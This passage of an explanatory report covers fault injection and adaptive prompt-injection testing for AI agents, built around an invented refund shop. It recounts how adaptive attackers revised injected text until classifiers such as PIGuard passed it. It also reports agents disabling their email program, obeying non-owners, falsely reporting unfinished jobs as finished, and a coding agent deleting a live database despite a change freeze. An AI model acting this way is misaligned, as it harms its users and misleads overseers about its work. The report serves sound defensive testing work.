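| Result in the wrong format | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Late response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Slightly wrong result | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
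| All types | 91.3% | 8.0% | 0.75% | 100% |

These are shares of reported faults. A developer whose tool fails every time will open an issue, while one whose call fails once will probably try again and forget it. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards lasting, reproducible faults and call their mix a stress profile, not a measure of how often tools fail in use. They point out that its shape resembles that of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, but 61.4% of those were reproducible, well below the 91% in their mix.

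The bias matters for double refunds, because they can't happen if the refund tool is permanently down but can if it fails intermittently and a retry goes through. The table also has no row for false failure reports, since it treats an error message the same whether or not the action took effect. MCP-Injector returns its error messages without passing the call on, so the failures it reports are always real.

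Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied the software around the model. From 13,602 closed reports and accepted fixes in 40 popular projects, they drew a sample of 385 faults and sorted them by hand into 34 types. The types fall into four groups, whose published counts add up to 370:

- infrastructure, such as installation and error handling (155 faults);
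- reasoning and control, such as scheduling steps and stopping (86);
- context and memory, including misread inputs (67);
- tools and outside services (62).

Much of this is no use to the shop. Of the 385 faults, 72 involved installing or updating other software, and these usually show up before an agent handles any money. Only 37 came from finished applications. But some of the faults can be used directly as test cases. In one project, a wrong setting made the whole process run several times and duplicated its tool calls. In another, faulty logic kept an agent from stopping, and in a third, the software hid an error from a database deletion.

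Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, 83.8% of whom said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. The gaps developers named included semantic failures, where the output looks fine but means the wrong thing. Both collections come from GitHub, where a fault appears only after somebody has noticed it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses public disclosures to compile 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 92 are failures with no attacker, and 87 of those had real consequences for someone. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The paper compares the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that all involve an attacker and together cover three of the registry's twelve kinds of attack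 surface. A company that tested its agent only on such a set would have no case like the Replit deletion. The registry can't be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

The labels in even a detailed record can hide an abnormal case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a scan of the raw logs in a collection of failed agent runs. In 45% of the hand-crafted examples, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The usual labels, which name a symptom or the agent responsible, had no category for this kind of failure.

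### Letting people and models search

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to provoke six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and a command line. The researchers wrote up eleven cases. One agent was pressed to keep a secret and had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program. Others got stuck in loops, obeyed people who were not their owners, or reported unfinished jobs as finished.

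A diagram would probably not have led anyone to the disabled email program. Shapira and colleagues call such discoveries "unknown unknowns", and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The refund shop could test for a similar failure by asking its agent to cancel a refund when it has no tool for cancelling. Some of the other failures would not apply to the refund agent, because the six agents could run any command and edit their own instructions, and the refund agent can do neither.

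A search like this does not measure how often failures happen, and finding nothing in two weeks would prove little. Searchers also tend to try what they enjoy. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining automated generation of hostile inputs, for breadth, with human testers, for depth. It also recommends a *shadow mode*, in which the agent works on real inputs while software blocks its actions. This would show the shop what its customers write, but it would not reveal the false report, because no money moves in shadow mode.

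### The families of cases

Most of the abnormal cases these searches find fall into nine families. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes several of these families among the causes of incidents.

- *Missing or late results.* A tool never answers, answers after the agent has moved on, or refuses because the agent has used up its quota of calls. In the GitHub reports, total silence was about five times as common as delay.
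- *Plausible but false data.* The result has the right format and the wrong content, so a format check passes it.
- *False reports of success or failure.* The tool's report doesn't match what happened. The agent's own report can be false too, as several of Shapira's were.
- *Contradictory instructions.* The operator's rules, the user's request and a note in a file point different ways, and the agent has to rank them.
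- *Hostile content.* Someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, which is known as *prompt injection*. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it.
- *Interruption halfway through an action.* Hosting platforms routinely restart, replace and shut down the programs they run. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), researchers compared the documentation of agent software with that of hosting platforms to see whether these ordinary events break agents that are otherwise working correctly.
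- *Corrupted memory.* Many agents keep notes between sessions. The notes can be wrong, out of date or altered by someone else, and one of Shah's projects stored its history with faulty timestamps.
- *Overload.* Too many requests arrive at once, or a conversation outgrows the amount of text that the model can process.
- *A command to stop.* The agent has to obey, and it has to leave any half-finished action in a state that someone can sort out. Barrett and colleagues expect badly timed commands to be especially troublesome, because an AI can act faster than the people supervising it.

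The families overlap, since an agent that restarts may also lose its memory. This overlap does little harm as long as each case is somewhere on the list. An empty family is a bigger concern, and the shop should be able to explain why it has no case there.

### Cutting the list down

If each family had ten members and each member needed 300 runs, the shop would need 27,000 runs for every new version of its agent. The usual shortcut is to test only the most severe member of each family and use its result for the whole family.

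This works only if harm rises with severity, which the rule on reactor pipe breaks does not assume. There is good reason for the same caution with AI agents. Li's office agents duplicated far more actions when the network delivered a request twice and returned an ordinary success message than after a timeout or a false error, even though the last two look more like faults.

Severity also depends on which loss the shop is considering. A refund tool that is down all day is the worst case for customers waiting for their money, but it doesn't cause double payments. The largest refund may not be the worst case either. Repeating a $500 refund costs more than repeating a $20 one, but an agent might check the ledger before repeating the $500 refund and skip the check for the $20 one.

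The shop could pilot each member of the family with 20 runs and give the worst the full test. But a fault that makes the agent fail 5% of the time has a 36% chance of causing no failure in 20 runs, so a clean pilot is a weak reason to drop a case. A better reason is that another case gives the agent the same information and calls for the same response. A timeout and an error message don't meet that condition, so one shouldn't be tested in place of the other.

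Combinations of abnormal cases are harder to cover. In *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), the US Department of Defense conceded that credible combinations of abnormal environments added risk and that nobody had tested them extensively. With one case from each of its nine families, the shop would have 36 pairs and 84 triples. At 300 runs per pair, the pairs alone would take 10,800 runs.

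Most pairs of faults can be tested later. If two faults each hit 1 request in 1,000 independently, they coincide once in a million requests, or about every 100 days at this shop. Two kinds of pair are worth testing early. The first is faults that share a cause and so coincide far more often. For example, a rush of orders could slow the ledger and make the refund tool time out at the same time. The second is a pair in which one fault weakens the agent's protection against the other. Li found that a lagging ledger makes checking before a retry much less reliable, so one case should combine a false report with a slow ledger.

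The last trap is a sudden worsening just past a tested value, which nuclear engineers call a cliff edge. Suppose the agent always waits a minute and then checks the ledger. If the ledger is 50 seconds behind, the agent never pays twice. At 70 seconds it may pay twice nearly every time, and a test at 50 would not reveal this. Cliff edges tend to occur at fixed settings, such as a waiting time, a maximum number of retries or the length of text the model can take in. The shop can list those settings and test on both sides of each. It should also test beyond the worst value it expects. If its ledger has never been more than two minutes behind, a test at four minutes shows whether there is a cliff edge not far beyond that.

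### The case table for the refund agent

The shop's table is invented, like the rest of the example. The earlier conditions still apply in every case: no order gets two refunds, each order ends up either settled or with a clerk, and no other order changes.

| Case | Version to test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| False report of failure | The money is sent and the tool reports an error. Test with the ledger current, then two and four minutes behind | One refund |
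| False report of success | The tool reports success but sends nothing | The customer is paid, or a clerk has a ticket |
| No answer | The call hangs, and the payment goes through after the agent has given up | One refund |
| False data | The order lookup shows $500; the ledger shows that the customer paid $50 | No refund above $50 |
| Contradictory instructions | Policy bars refunds after 30 days; a note on the order allows one after 40 | No refund; a clerk decides |
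| Hostile content | The customer's message includes a forged approval from a manager | No refund |
| Interruption | The agent restarts after the payment but before marking the order as refunded | One refund |
| Corrupted memory | The agent's notes list a refunded order as unpaid | No second refund |
| Overload | A day's 10,000 requests arrive in an hour, and the tool rejects half the calls | Every order is settled or has a ticket |
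| Command to stop | A clerk halts all refunds while one call is unanswered | No new refund calls; a ticket for the open order |
| Combination | The tool falsely reports failure, then the agent restarts | One refund |

The limit of 1 failure in 100 suits most of these rows, but it means little for the forged approval, because a customer who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it with others.

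Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down what they have left out, and the shop has left out the case where the ledger itself is wrong. The agent would then have nothing reliable to check against, so no test could fairly pass or fail it. The shop would have to find that error by comparing the ledger with its bank statements.

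## Injecting faults into tools, data and state

The shop's refund tool gives a false report about ten times a day. Testers can't choose which orders this affects, and each mistake costs money. They therefore cause the false report themselves in a copy of the system where no money moves, and repeat it as often as they need.

### A layer between the agent and its tools

The usual test rig is a small program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent calls it as though it were the tool, and it calls the real tool as though it were the agent, so neither side needs any changes. MCP-Injector, the rig that Iannillo and colleagues built, handles every call in four steps:

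1. *Observe.* The program reads which tool the agent is calling and with what values.
2. *Decide.* It looks up its list of faults, checks whether an earlier fault is still in force, and uses a random number to settle whether to interfere and how.
3. *Act.* It passes the call on unchanged, holds it up, blocks it or alters the reply.
4. *Record.* It writes what it did to a log.

The program can inject six faults. It can return an error message, delay a call by 30 seconds, or never answer. It can change the reply to the wrong type of data, such as a number where the agent expects text. It can also keep the reply's format but corrupt its content, by altering about 8% of the words or replacing about 35% of them.

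None of MCP-Injector's six faults reproduces the shop's false report, because its errors always mean that nothing has happened. The shop has to write a seventh fault that passes on the refund request, lets the payment go through, and then replaces the confirmation with an error message. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the reverse for an airline, blocking a change to a reservation but still giving the agent the usual success message. This is the second case in the shop's table.

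For the false-data case, the layer changes the price in the order lookup but leaves the ledger alone, so that the agent can still find the true price. For corrupted memory, testers edit the agent's notes before the run starts. For an interruption, they kill the agent's process at a chosen moment. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* uses three such moments: after the software has reserved an action, just before the action takes effect, and just after it takes effect but before the software has recorded it. The last corresponds to the shop's interruption case.

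### How long a fault lasts

A rig also needs rules for how long each fault lasts. In MCP-Injector, a transient fault disrupts one call. A permanent fault disrupts every later call in the run, to any tool. An intermittent fault stays active for about four calls on average, and each of those calls has at most a 10% chance of failing.

This made intermittent faults much rarer than their 8% share of the researchers' list would suggest. A typical run made only two tool calls, so they seldom had a chance to occur. Of the 1,905 faults in the log, 1,896 were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the other nine are too few to show how agents handle brief faults. This is a serious gap for the shop, because a double refund can happen only if the tool still pays when the agent retries. The difference between the list and the log is also a good reason to count faults from the log rather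 than the settings.

To make a schedule repeatable, testers fix the *seed*, the number from which the program generates its random choices. The same seed and sequence of calls produce the same faults in the same places, but the agent may not make the same calls, since its behaviour varies between runs. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) instead ties the fault to a specific point in the run, such as the first call to a particular tool. It runs the agent once without a fault and saves every tool reply. It then runs the agent again, returning the saved replies with exactly one changed. Calls with no saved reply go to the real tool. A developer can then apply a fix and repeat the same fault to see whether the failure goes away.

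Saved replies work for tools that only read data. A refund changes the ledger, so a saved ledger page would be out of date as soon as the agent issued another refund. The shop therefore needs a working copy of its payment service, which testers reset before every run. Mazumder and Lia also warn that the fault-free run makes real calls, so developers should exclude destructive tools from it.

The shop can return the false report on the first refund call in each run and let the tool work normally after that. This schedule needs no random numbers, and it tests the case in every run where the agent calls the refund tool.

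### Running the same task with and without the fault

A failure under a fault proves little if the agent would have failed anyway. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the fault-injection layer, with the layer passing everything through unchanged, and with the layer injecting faults. The pass-through runs showed no clear sign that the layer itself disturbed the agents, although the researchers could not rule out a slight effect in one of their six combinations of model and software. They subtracted each task's fault-free score from its score under faults, using the same seed for both. A stricter method, used by He and colleagues, tests a model under a fault only on tasks that it first solved without one.

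Two runs can also return the same fault message when different things happened. Li describes a benchmark by Sun (2026) that builds such pairs from 81 templates of software-engineering tasks. The shop could easily do the same by having the refund tool report the same error in two runs, one where the refund went through and one where it failed. An agent that always retries pays the customer twice in the first run, and one that never retries and tells nobody leaves the customer unpaid in the second. To pass both, the agent has to check the ledger or hand the order to a clerk.

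### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Iannillo and colleagues gave 25 tasks to three agent frameworks, the software that runs a model in a loop and passes its calls to the tools. They ran each framework on every task with two models and three seeds in each of the three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. An AI judge scored each finished run from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs got 0.

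With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Most of the drop came from worse answers, since agents still finished between 88% and 97% of runs, depending on the model and framework, compared with at least 95% without faults. These figures slightly understate the effect because 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition met no fault, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. The runs that did meet a fault averaged 2.72.

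The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one and finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%). But the margin of error on the share kept is more than 35 percentage points in either direction, and both models were limited to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, which may have hurt the larger, more verbose model. The result is good evidence against assuming that a larger model will cope better, though it doesn't show that size never helps.

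Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, had found that most models cope well with failing tools. They interfered with 20% of tool calls, and fault-robustness scores on the customer-service benchmark clustered near the maximum of 1.

| | Iannillo and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fault | An error on every call to every tool until the run ends | A timeout or error on a single call |
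| Models | Two open models from one family | 15 models from three companies, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Measure | An AI judge's score for the answer, 0 to 10 | Tasks solved with faults ÷ tasks solved without |

The fault mix probably explains most of the disagreement. Iannillo and colleagues drew their faults from problem reports on GitHub, which mostly describe lasting failures. In the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, network failures and refusals because of too many calls, and each affected one call. Many of these faults may never have reached the agent. In the published pseudocode, the layer itself tries up to three times to recover before it reports anything, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three attempts fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With faults injected into 20% of calls, the agent would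 see a fault on about 2% of them, and roughly four in five runs of a ten-call task would contain no visible fault. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, it mainly shows that agents cope with a rare, brief error.

The low scores have the opposite problem. An agent whose tools are all permanently broken often cannot do the task, and the judge marked it down for that. On a map task, one agent replied that it could not query the search tool and offered to try another approach. It scored 0.0 on every measure. On another task, an agent worked out unit conversions from memory without calling the conversion tool, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. At a refund desk, admitting the failure would be the safe reply, as long as a clerk was also told. The fall to 3.23 therefore shows how much less useful the agents became, but gives little evidence of whether they did harm.

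The agents' behavior after a failed call is more relevant to the double refund. In 57% of cases they called a different tool next, in 22% they stopped and answered, and in 21% they called the failing tool again. In 38 runs an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 12 retries. In the records the researchers read, the models suggested that the request format was wrong, and none identified the fault as permanent. The 12 retries did no harm because the calls really had failed. If a refund tool had issued the refund but reported an error each time, 12 retries could have cost the shop $6,000.

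### False data is harder than an error message

Mazumder and Lia compared faults by how visible they are to the agent. They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios and ran them on five agents built from four models. In one family of 40 scenarios, a call times out, returns a server error, is refused for lack of permission, or returns a renamed field. The agent passes if it reports the problem and doesn't invent a result. In another family, the reply arrives normally but its content is out of date, contradicts another tool, answers a different question, or is empty. The agent passes if it flags the defect.

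| Agent | Tool errors, passed of 40 | Plausible false data, passed of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first set-up | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second set-up | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |
| Total of 200 | 184 | 95 |

In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, with the year beside it. Three of the five agents reported the 2011 figure as current. The other two accounted for the year and reported about 1.43 billion.

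Empty replies are especially dangerous for the refund shop because an empty page can mean either that there is no payment or that the lookup failed. The agents passed only 21 of the 50 scenarios of this kind. If the refund agent checks the ledger after an error, gets an empty page and wrongly concludes that no money has gone out, it will pay a second time. The shop should add this case to its table.

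These scores are a rough guide. The researchers wrote the false-data scenarios themselves and say the findings should count as a hypothesis. Each fault type has only ten scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios in the main comparison but five of the same ten in a later baseline. Only one of the four models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dates from 2026. But the gap between the two fault families is large, and every agent showed it.

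*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two still older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and handling returns, and used programs to check the final state of the system. With one type of fault at a time, Gemini succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies and 93.75% with rate limits, where the tool temporarily refuses calls because there have been too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by four runs, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

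Gupta also found that some agents gave up on a task after a rate limit when they should have tried again. Combining reworded requests with injected faults lowered Gemini's success rate further, from 96.9% to 84.0%. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a design that also made the model reflect on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

### When retrying is always safe

The rigs of Iannillo, Rabanser and Gupta share a gap that matters a great deal to the refund shop. According to their published descriptions, the real tool has not acted when a rig returns an error or a timeout. A retry can't duplicate anything, so in these tests an agent that retries without checking does as well as one that checks first.

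Mazumder and Lia's most effective fix was software around the tool that automatically repeats a failed call. It raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10 but did not help with out-of-date data. If the shop wrapped its refund tool in the same software, every false report of failure would cause a second payment, and the model would never receive the error that might have prompted it to check the ledger. A test has to cover the whole system, including any automatic retries, because the model may not control them.

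*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) added a check between a failed tool call and its retry. This significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested, while task success stayed high.

The November 2026 study *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* examined the surrounding software in the most detail. It collected 96 responses from two models in advance and replayed them in every trial, so that the set-ups faced identical requests. A record kept by the receiving system, separate from the software under test, showed which actions had really taken effect. The full set-up has three protections against repeated and lost actions:

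- It writes each action to a lasting log before sending it.
- It attaches an idempotency key to each request.
- After a crash, it asks the receiving system what happened, a step called reconciliation.

In 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, the full set-up never repeated an action, while each of three simpler set-ups repeated an action in 117. When the reply was lost or late, the full set-up repeated an action in 0 of 100 trials, compared with 66 of 100 for the simpler set-ups.

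Removing one protection at a time showed what each did. Without the log and the steps that depend on it, no action ran twice, but in all 170 trials the action took effect and the software had no finished record of it. Without reconciliation, no action ran twice either, but the outcome stayed uncertain every time.

With full protection, the software handled about one seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest set-up. It also did not mark an action as finished if it could not save its evidence, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when the testers made those saves fail. In the shop, each unresolved action would become a ticket for a clerk. The study ran on single machines with a test database in place of an outside service. The model responses were fixed in advance, so the study can't show whether a model would choose to retry. The shop has to test that with the live agent.

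### Whether the agent saw the evidence in time

Suppose the refund agent issues two refunds for the same order. It may have seen the first refund in the ledger and paid again, checked the ledger only after paying again, or never checked it. All three count as failures under the shop's limit, but they need different repairs. A better prompt to check the ledger may be enough for an agent that never checks, but it won't help one that sees the first refund and pays anyway.

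He and colleagues worked out how to tell these apart. In their scheme, a fault counts as ignored evidence only if the agent saw valid contrary evidence before it first used the false fact. A use is any message, tool call or hand-over that depends on the fact. A call that merely looks the fact up doesn't count. The contrary evidence is valid if it meets five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false fact.
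- It concerns the same item.
- It concerns the same request or the same moment.
- The test layer has not altered it to agree with the false fact.
- Together with what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the false fact.

For the refund agent, valid evidence would be the ledger entry for the right order, read after the payment appeared there. He and colleagues also included a case in their test only after finding a sequence of ordinary steps that would reveal the truth in time. Without that check, testers could blame an agent for missing something it had no way to see.

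Five models were tested on simulated airline and shop tasks, with a fault injected in 1,191 runs. The clearest results come from the first run of each case in which a reservation change was blocked but reported as successful. In 101 of these 141 runs, the agent treated the change as made, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

| When the agent saw that the reservation was unchanged | Runs that adopted the false fact |
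|---|---|
| Before first using the false fact | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Contrary evidence reached the agent in 44 of the 101 runs, but the agent saw it in time in only 17 of them. Describing all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would exaggerate by a factor of more than two.

DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the success message in all 30 of its runs and never reread the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it before relying on the message in all 29 of its runs, and went wrong once. Small changes to the interface also affected behavior. In a follow-up with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back. Agents then read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adopted the false fact in all 115, up from 76. The shop can try the reverse by adding "check the ledger before retrying" to the refund tool's error message and measuring whether it helps.

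Agents sometimes rely on false information even when they have seen evidence against it. In another fault, the layer moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. The same reply showed both dates, but the agents still used the impossible date in all 149 runs. With the false success message, 14 of the 17 agents that had seen the truth in time were still repeating the false claim at the end. Of the 27 that saw it late, 26 had dropped the claim. In a refund case, dropping the claim late would not undo a second payment.

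Finding the step where an agent first uses a false fact is hard to automate. He et al. gave AI judges the full record and a description of the fault, and the judges identified the exact step in only about half of the runs where the agent had adopted the false fact. The shop's task is easier because the false fact causes harm at the second refund call, and the layer's log already shows when the agent made that call and when it read the ledger.

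### What the test report must contain

A pass rate alone omits most of the findings from these experiments. The following entries are invented examples for a test of false failure reports.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The frozen model, instructions, tools and settings, with automatic retries switched off |
| Fault | The first refund call goes through, and the agent receives a server error. The ledger shows the payment at once, and later calls work normally |
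| Faults delivered | 400 runs. The agent received the false report in 391 and made no refund call in 9 |
| Same orders without the fault | One correct refund in 398, handed to a clerk in 2 |
| Outcomes in the 391 runs | One refund and a settled order in 371, handed to a clerk in 17, paid twice in 3, unresolved in 0 |
| Source of the outcomes | The ledger of the test payment service, which neither the agent nor the layer can edit |
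| Evidence in the 3 failures | The agent read the ledger before the second payment in 1 and never read it in 2 |
| Repeating the test | The code of the layer, the starting state of each order and the log of every call |
| Not tested | A slow ledger, an empty ledger page, two faults at once |

The outcomes entry records hand-overs and completed refunds separately, so a reader can see whether the agent is safe because it checks the ledger or because it passes every difficult order to a clerk. The paired runs without the fault show how many orders the agent would have handed over anyway.

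The shop should count the nine runs without a refund call separately. They contain no false report, so they provide no evidence about how the agent handles one, and the failure rate excluding them is 3 in 391. If the shop counted them as passes, an agent could improve its score by refusing more refunds. The shop should also read those nine transcripts, because an approved refund that the agent never sends is a failure under a different row of its table.

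He and colleagues recommend that every claim in a report state the number of runs that could support it. From this test, the shop can report that its agent paid twice in 3 of 391 false reports. To report how often the agent pays again after reading the ledger, the shop still needs to count all the runs in which the agent read the ledger before deciding, including those in which it didn't pay again.

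## Testing with attackers who adapt

The refund tool's false report is the same in every run of the shop's test, even when the agent catches it by checking the ledger. A dishonest customer can notice such a check and try another way around it. The shop's case table covers these customers in one row, a message with a forged approval from a manager. The shop could test that row like the others, by writing 400 forged approvals and counting the wrongful refunds. Even if the agent refuses all 400, a dishonest customer will write another, read the refusal, and change the wording until something works. If the customer posts that wording online and 200 people each use it once on a $500 order, the shop loses $100,000.

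The 400 messages are a *fixed attack set*, meaning hostile inputs that testers write before the test and do not change in response to the system. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker repeatedly revises a hostile input based on the system's responses. Both kinds of test produce an *attack success rate*, the share of attack scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The two rates can differ greatly for the same agent, because a fixed set measures robustness to what *AutoPI* (2026), a tool for adaptive attacks, calls a "frozen distribution".

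### Describing an attacker instead of listing messages

Since no list of messages can cover the case, the requirement has to describe the person writing them. The description needs at least five entries:

- *Access* is the material the attacker can write to. The shop's customers can write messages, but they can't edit the agent's instructions or the ledger.
- *Knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the defences. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, assume that the attacker knows everything except secret credentials. This is normal practice in computer security, since a defence that depends on nobody knowing about it stops working when somebody finds out.
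- *Feedback* is what the attacker learns from each try. Some attackers can inspect a model's internal workings, some see only its output, and some see only whether the attack worked.
- *Attempts* is the number of tries allowed per scenario.
- *Help* is whatever produces the next try: a person, a search program, or an AI model of a stated capability.

The attacker also needs a goal that software can check. In the shop's case, the attacker's goal is to make the ledger show a refund that the shop did not owe.

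### The fixed attacks of AgentDojo

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) became the most popular test of prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary jobs in simulated settings such as a bank, a workplace chat and a travel service. The attacker's text appears in something the agent has to read, such as a bill or a hotel review, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Three of the settings contain 57 user tasks and 21 attacker goals, which combine into 389 cases. The standard attack uses the same handwritten message in every case.

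Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, so they were a reasonable place to start. By the middle of 2025, however, they had stopped working on the newest models, and a low success rate became hard to interpret. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, so any defence added to that model was bound to score well.

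Researchers still publish defences without testing them against attackers who adapt. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to behave the same way with and without injected text. This cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for one model, with very little loss in its ability to do ordinary work. However, the threat model covers only attacks chosen independently of the defended model, so the 1.0% does not estimate how often an attacker who revises their attacks would succeed.

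### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Each attack ran as a loop in which the attacker proposed text, scored how close it came to working, and used the best versions to write the next ones. The attacker was a search program, a model trained by trial and error, or people in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

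The twelve defences work in four ways. Some add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking which text comes from outside. Some train the model to ignore instructions in data. Some put a classifier in front of the model to remove suspicious text, and some run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. All four approaches failed against adaptive attacks. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the search program. For two prompt-based defences, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

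A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search program beat it 76% of the time without being told that it existed. When the researchers gave the program a full description of MELON, its success rate rose to 95%. Keeping a defence secret may therefore help a company, but not much.

On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time.

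These rates don't predict how often the average dishonest customer would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing, and for each defence they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Two of the twelve defences were aimed mainly at *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the attacker, and the tests differed too much between defences to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. Their study does show that the original 2% can't be used as an upper limit.

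### Six tries and a success count

Well-funded laboratories are not the only ones that can do this. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker far less to work with. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask for. It learns only how many times each version of its text succeeded, much as a thief who redirects payments can count the money that arrives. A commercial AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studies the earlier versions and their scores and writes a new one. It gets six rounds for each target.

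They tested ten defences with this attacker. PIGuard, a classifier that removes sentences resembling injected instructions, had stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini. After the six rounds, attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The successful text no longer looked like an instruction. In one example it read as part of an ordinary bill, so the classifier passed it on and the agent paid the attacker. The success rate rose less on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0% to 4.6%, and on the more recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 0% to 8.2%.

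Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same classifier. Their attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, and they used a different model and far more computing, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Still, the reported success rates for this product are now 0%, 28% and 71%, and none of them means much without a description of the attacker.

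Longer searches helped only a little, raising the attacker's success rate from 26.0% with two rounds to 30.8% with twelve. More feedback could even reduce success, which fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues showed the attacker why each version had failed, along with the classifier's scores. The attacker focused so heavily on evading the classifier that its text no longer persuaded the agent. So a shop can't assume that the attacker with the most information is the most dangerous, and should test with more than one kind.

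The wording of the user's own request made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside material:

- A *fully specified* request gives the action and all its details, such as a change to a stated address.
- A request with *open details* gives the action but leaves, say, the amount and the payee to a bill.
- A request with an *open action* tells the agent to do whatever some document says, such as everything on a to-do list.

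With PIGuard in place, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 54.2% of the open-action cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. The first figure comes from only 24 cases built on four user tasks. In a second benchmark with 114 open-action cases, attacks again succeeded more often in the open-action cases in two of three settings, but neither type was clearly more vulnerable in the third. The pattern is still plausible, because an agent told to follow instructions in a document has little basis for rejecting other instructions it finds there.

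The refund agent has this kind of job. If the shop tells it to "deal with the customer's message", the customer decides what the job is. A narrower instruction, to check whether a given order qualifies and to refund only the price in the ledger, gives a hostile message less influence over the task. Defences that restrict the agent's actions, such as Progent, held attack success to 11% or less in every category.

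### Fixed attacks rank models in the wrong order

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, shows a further problem. Researchers ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original hostile text and then with up to 64 attempts at revising it. Five of the seven appear here, with attack success in per cent:

| Model behind the agent | Original text | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, goals that change something |
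|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 91.4 |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the original text, but once attackers revise the text, they succeed against Kimi K2 three times as often as against Claude Sonnet 5. A shop that chose its model from the original results would have picked the one more vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

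The last column counts only attacks meant to change something in an application, not those meant to alter the agent's answer. This column matters most for a refund desk, because a misleading reply costs the shop less than a wrongful payment. It also shows the clearest differences between the models.

### A swarm of attacking agents

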